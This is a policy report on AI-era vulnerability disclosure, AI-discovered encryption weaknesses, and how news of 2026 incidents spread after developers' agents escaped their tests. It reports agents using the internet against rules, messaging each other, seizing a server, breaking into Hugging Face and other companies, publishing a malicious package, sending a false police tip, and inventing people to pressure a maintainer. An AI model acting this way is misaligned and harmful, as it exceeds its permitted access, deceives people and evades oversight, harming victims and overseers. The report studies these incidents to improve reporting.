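| Project | Founders | What it does, according to Moussouris |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Coordinates the disclosure of flaws |
| Athena | Chainguard, with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | Organizes findings |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells repairs |

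Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, sees no clear need for a separate clearinghouse and would rather give existing bodies more resources. Stamos thinks the private sector is already doing well without government help. CISA says Gold Eagle adds to private efforts rather than replacing them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Lorenc, who runs one of the private projects, expects to work with it. He imagines a flowchart that shows whom to tell about each flaw and in what order.

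Nobody seems to have published such a flowchart, and one would help the bank's team. The team could reasonably report the flaw to the library's maintainer, Akrites, Athena or VINCE, but telling all four would create the duplicates that these projects are supposed to remove. Unlike the private projects, the government has intelligence on what foreign spies and criminals are planning. If officials know that attackers are interested in water systems, they can give a flaw in a utility's software higher priority without explaining why. That would be a better use of Gold Eagle than trying to direct everyone's search for flaws, because, as Moussouris points out, researchers outside the program will keep examining whatever they like.

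Companies must also be willing to take part. Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, said there was little detail about what protections companies would get, which could discourage them from reporting an unrepaired flaw. The short extensions of the 2015 Act add to the uncertainty. The bank has another reason to hesitate, because its own systems use the library and would be exposed if the report leaked.

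The government did not name the participating companies when it launched Gold Eagle, though Anthropic has said it would take part. Moussouris urged the government to measure repair rates and times before and after the launch. By early December 2026, nearly five months after the launch, it had apparently published no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gold Eagle has helped. A count of reports received would be of little help, as CISA's automated exchange has shown. The time between the bank's report and the day the utility installs the repair would be far more informative.

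### Weaknesses in encryption

Gold Eagle's procedure works only if someone can repair the flaw. In late 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. No single company can repair an encryption method, and replacing one means changing phones, bank systems, websites and industrial machines, which can take years. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once there is a way to break the encryption.

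The first case was fairly easy. In early November, according to the news site Digg, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption. Organizations already had good reason to stop using it, so publishing the news mainly gave them one more reason to do so.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers with results from an internal Claude model. They concern lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack lets a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than the exponential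 time that designers of encryption hope for.

Because Anthropic had published the work, outsiders could examine it. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards based on lattices. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to the new methods. On December 3, NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

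In the same week, US officials urged organizations to replace their current encryption faster because of unpublished findings about it, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the findings were separate from the lattice results, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. According to a summary on Digg, the New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks,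 but they did not announce a pause.

There is a good argument for keeping the details secret. Publishing an attack on a method that banks and hospitals will still be using in three years would give criminals a long time to exploit it. Coordinated disclosure allows a short period of secrecy because a repair is coming, but here the repair means replacing the method, which many places have barely begun to do.

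The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. This is a strong argument against a pause, because if a foreign company's model finds the same weakness next year, an American pause would only have left defenders less time to prepare. It offers less support for publishing at once, since even a few months' delay gives organizations time to change their most important systems.

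Secrecy also makes the warning harder to act on. Outside cryptographers could check the lattice results within days and advise people not to panic, but they can't do the same for findings they haven't seen. Foreign organizations may also give less weight to the NSA's advice, because the agency reads foreign communications and could benefit if other countries kept using weak encryption.

A hospital or water utility needs to know which of its systems use the weak method, which to replace first, and by what date. It doesn't need to know how the attack works, so officials could provide much of what it needs without publishing the attack. But naming the weak method would also show other researchers where to point their own AI models, so a more useful warning may lead someone else to find the flaw sooner.

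## Attacks by AI agents and the federal task force, July to December 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers' own AI agents attacked real organizations during tests. Such attacks are more awkward for a developer to report than a flaw in someone else's software. OpenAI and Anthropic reported cases, as did Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) also names Google and Meta. Many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

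No single institution was responsible for sharing this kind of news. The table shows when it reached people, based mostly on the organizations' own accounts.

| | Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI's models) | Break-ins at three companies (Anthropic's models) | False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic's model) | British test (mostly Anthropic's model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 8–13 | From April | July 18 | July 25–28 |
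| Who raised the alarm | Hugging Face, by July 16 | Anthropic, July 23–24 | Anthropic | AISI, July 28 |
| When the affected party heard | July 20 | July 27 | October 7 | By August 4 |
| When government heard | By July 16, from Hugging Face | Not mentioned in the announcement | By October 9 | At once, since AISI is part of it |
| When other developers heard | July 21 at the latest | July 30 at the latest | October 9 at the latest | By August 4 |
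| When the public heard | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | July 30 | October 9 | August 4 |

### Eight weeks of signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, shows that the company had signs of trouble long before the intrusion. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test of hacking skills. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied software packages. The responders shut the server down and tightened the rules. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

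At this stage, OpenAI shared only the flaw the agents had used, which it reported on July 6 to JFrog, the maker of the server's software. Coordinated disclosure worked for the flaw, but the more important news was that agents had found it, used it and helped one another without being asked. Other developers run similar tests and could have checked them for the same behavior. OpenAI could have told the other members of the Frontier Model Forum in confidence, because the forum's agreement covers a model's ability to act on its own.

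OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. If so, information sharing first failed inside the company, and no outside channel could have made up for that. Axios reported the early signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

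The two companies then spent several days investigating the same event without knowing it. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's responders to files the agents had stored outside the company, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies shared their findings and saw the connection that same day.

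Ordinary cyber sharing might have helped here, without a new law or any special knowledge of AI. A server name is an indicator, the kind of information sharing centers were built to distribute. Hugging Face had extracted indicators from a log of more than 17,000 actions, though its announcement listed none of them. If it had sent the server name to a center that OpenAI belonged to, OpenAI might have recognized its own server before July 20. It is unclear how early Hugging Face identified the name, so OpenAI might have done so only a few hours or a few days sooner.

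Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the log. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a program that gives trusted security teams fuller access to its models. A hospital in the same position would probably not have had an alternative model ready. A sharing center could arrange fuller model access for its members in advance, so that victims can work out what happened and warn others sooner.

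Three days after OpenAI's announcement of July 21, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that industry figures wanted to know far more about how the models had got out. The full report came five weeks after the announcement, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The accounts also differ on the starting date, which is July 8 in OpenAI's timeline and July 9 in a Fortune (2026) timeline based on Hugging Face's account.

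### What Anthropic found in its logs

OpenAI's announcement quickly prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By July 24 it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the companies on July 27, though it could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed anything. It told the public on July 30.

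A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they had no internet access and that everything they saw was a simulation. In one case, Claude published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic shared indicators from that case with the operators of the package site, as it would have after an ordinary attack.

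This is the best evidence from the summer that one developer's disclosure can help others. Once Anthropic learned that such a thing could happen, it knew where to look, without needing any technical details from OpenAI. A confidential warning in late May could have prompted the same search two months earlier.

In August, however, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of test runs that it had overlooked in its search. They included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search that followed, covering about 481 million records, in which no other case as serious was found.

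Anthropic and OpenAI both took far longer to notice the cases than to tell the other companies involved. Anthropic contacted the three companies within three days of identifying the cases, but the first one had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. OpenAI informed Hugging Face a day after the alert of July 19, though the delay was longer if measured from the earlier alerts. A company usually decides for itself when it knew enough for the delay to be counted.

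Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers less serious behavior, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

One of these cases shows that a delay in reporting can do harm even when the incident is minor. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on July 18 when it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October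 7. That was 81 days after the tip and two days before the public report. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably affected investigators little, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This left other organizations without information they could use. In one case, Claude used a basic flaw in a piece of software to run commands on a server, and anyone else who runs that software would want to know which software it was. CISA or MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments, could pass on that information in confidence.

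### A government laboratory as the source

In the British case, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge a total of 122 times, deliberately switching on internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and an OpenAI model took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

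Someone publicly challenged the code while the agent was still running, but presumably could not have known that it came from a British government test. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had interacted with. AISI published its account on August 4.

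The dates suggest a missed opportunity to warn AISI. By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. From July 25, AISI's agents, most often running on the same model, also attacked real systems. Anthropic's July announcement does not list AISI among the organizations the company notified on July 27, and AISI's announcement does not mention a warning.

A warning might not have changed much, since AISI left internet access on even though OpenAI's announcement was already public. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. But a call from Anthropic about the model AISI was testing would have been much harder to overlook than news about another company's model. That call would have required only someone at Anthropic whose job included considering who else was running Mythos 5 without its usual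 safeguards, not a new institution.

Cooperation was better afterward. On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why the model behaved as it did. AISI (2026) looked for lessons about oversight that would apply outside testing, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." Other developers and testers can use both analyses to design their next tests, but they were published almost three months after the event, too late to serve as warnings.

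### Which channels carried the news

Several existing channels could have carried some of this information. The table compares what those channels could have handled with what the organizations are known to have done.

| Channel | What it could have carried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | Flaws that the agents found | OpenAI told JFrog on July 6 and reported further flaws after the intrusion |
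| Law enforcement | The intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported it by July 16 |
| CISA's voluntary channels | Hugging Face's indicators | The July announcements do not mention CISA |
| Frontier Model Forum | Early signs that agents were acting on their own | The July announcements do not mention the Forum |
| California and EU reporting laws | Incidents above a legal threshold | California decided that the intrusion fell below its threshold; OpenAI reported it to the European AI Office |
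| Public announcements | Whatever the organization chose to reveal | OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review |

The Forum's exchanges are confidential, so members may have shared information even though the announcements do not mention the Forum. But Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that Anthropic had received no earlier warning.

The law mattered even less in the smaller cases, which Anthropic and AISI reported voluntarily. The false tip was far below California's threshold and would hardly count as a serious incident under the EU's AI Act, and Britain's 2018 rules did not cover the AISI test.

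Public databases recorded the breach quickly but could not identify whose AI agent had caused it. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is dated July 20, one day before OpenAI came forward. The entry relied on what Hugging Face had made public, which did not include that information.

In a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment," including behavior that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. It promised a framework and said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world. Other developers could at least criticize or adopt that framework. Its value would depend mostly on whether it covers events like those of May and June, when agents had misbehaved but had not yet harmed anyone outside.

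### When the source is a member

Sharing centers assume that their members are victims of the same outsiders. Many of their practices follow from this, including the rule that alerts don't name the company that reported the attack. Suppose OpenAI had told a center in mid-July that a member's agents had escaped and broken into another company. An anonymous alert would have let other developers check their own tests, but it would have been much less useful to Hugging Face, which needed to know whom to call.

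Calling the source also works better here than in an ordinary attack. If a bank blocks the server criminals are using to attack it, they will move to another. OpenAI could end the test and shut down the model, and it did so once it understood what was happening. The fastest way to protect a victim is therefore for the developer to have someone who answers the phone at any hour and can check whether an agent belongs to the company.

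Such a contact would be useful outside tests too. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that several American banks cannot tell whether the AI agents entering customers' accounts are rogue or acting for the customers. Such a bank does not know whether it has an incident to report. It would often find out if it could send the agent's traces to the main developers and get an answer within the hour. The developers would need rules for protecting their own customers' privacy when they replied, and an agent running on an open-weight model might have no developer who could recognize it.

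Obtaining evidence is a harder problem, because most of it is in the developer's private records. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems because it involved thousands of actions. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into noticed nothing, so even a legal duty to report would not have led them to alert a sharing center or a regulator. A reporting duty on developers works only if they search their records.

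Those records are far too large for people to read. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests, Johnson reports. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that its first scan had flagged. This is probably the only practical method, but outsiders must then depend on a developer's own model to find the developer's failures. Giving independent reviewers access to the records helps. The fourth Anthropic case was discovered because the company was preparing records for METR, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine its models' behavior.

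Finally, a bank that reports an attack may look careless, but a developer that reports its agent's break-in at another company may also be admitting that it caused the damage. The 2015 Act would not protect the developer against a lawsuit over the intrusion itself. According to OpenAI's report, the company hired experts including the security firm CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way, partly to keep the findings confidential if they are sued.

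The fear of admitting fault can also affect what a company says. In July, Anthropic argued that its cases were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" and listed how they differed from OpenAI's. The distinction is reasonable, since Anthropic's models believed they were in a simulation, at least at first, but it was also convenient for a company that sells its models as safe. Anthropic's much harsher description of Mythos 5 in October suggests that it doesn't always choose the more favorable interpretation.

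The developers still disclosed these incidents, and some could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI had less choice than Anthropic, because Hugging Face had already gone public and had the name of OpenAI's server. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, so its disclosure is better evidence of good faith. But Anthropic disclosed nine days after OpenAI, when admitting a similar failure was less damaging than going first would have been. One company's disclosure can encourage others to follow, but this gives companies little incentive to go first.

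### The White House task force

President Trump announced a federal AI task force on October 4, after the main incidents had become public. Geller reported the next day that Trump called it the "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, is a vice chair. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* in mid-October that the group had adopted its charter.

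The task force set up three subcommittees at its first meeting, according to EconoTimes. They cover coordination with the companies that run private infrastructure, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. On November 12, members discussed how to get infrastructure operators to describe AI-powered attacks "without fear of legal consequences," according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

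The 2015 Act already removes part of these operators' fear of sharing information, but they still risk penalties and lawsuits over the breach itself. The task force cannot stop customers from suing, because that would take an act of Congress. But regulators can waive penalties for banks and energy companies, so the government could offer them something like the bargain that pilots get for reporting their mistakes. This would be a new and valuable incentive, but regulators would have to agree to it, and they might not want to waive penalties for years of poor security just because a bank filed a report on time.

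The second topic of the November meeting, national standards for AI developers, is more relevant to the summer's incidents. Michael discussed progress on these standards, which would cover how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They could require a developer to notify the victim, which neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act specifically does. They could also, as LawAI proposed for California, count the reporting deadline from an observable event, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test. Nothing published so far shows whether the draft does either.

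So far the task force has a charter and three subcommittees but has adopted no rules or legal protections. Reuters gave no date for another meeting. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, noted that the 2015 Act was due to expire the following month, which makes it harder for a company's lawyers to rely on a promise of legal protection.

The makeup of the task force may also discourage companies from reporting. A developer whose agent has broken into someone's systems would be reporting to a body led by Clayton, the head of American intelligence, with a subcommittee on law enforcement. His position could help, since intelligence agencies may know when a foreign group is behind an attack. But the task force does not offer the distance from enforcement that NASA gives pilots who report mistakes.

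The most common criticism, which Geller was still reporting in November, is that the task force does not include CISA and may struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Involving CISA also matters legally, because a company that bypasses the agency usually loses the 2015 Act's protection against lawsuits over sharing. If the task force encouraged operators to report directly to it, they could face the legal consequences it wants to remove. The task force could avoid this by sending every report through CISA first.

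On November 17, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also pressed the task force, writing to Clayton that AI helps attackers find and use weaknesses faster than many organizations can respond. They asked for a national effort to strengthen defenses. The senators treat AI mainly as a tool for finding flaws and attacking systems, which is the problem Gold Eagle addresses. Better defenses would also have helped Hugging Face, since an organization under attack has to stop an intruder before finding out who sent it.

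CISA has taken part in the wider federal response. On October 16, it joined the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI standards center in publishing voluntary guidance on test environments for frontier models. The agencies wrote that the summer's incidents "introduce novel considerations for incident prevention, response, and reporting." But the recommendations that Johnson describes are mostly about prevention, such as stronger technical controls and independent auditors, rather than whom a developer should tell when an agent escapes.

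Two of them could still improve reporting indirectly. The agencies want testers to look for signs that agents are communicating without permission, one of the first things OpenAI's staff noticed in May. They also want senior executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. On June 27, OpenAI left that decision to the staff on call. An executive might have made the same choice, but would have known about the agents' activity 11 days before they reached the internet and began looking for material on Hugging Face.
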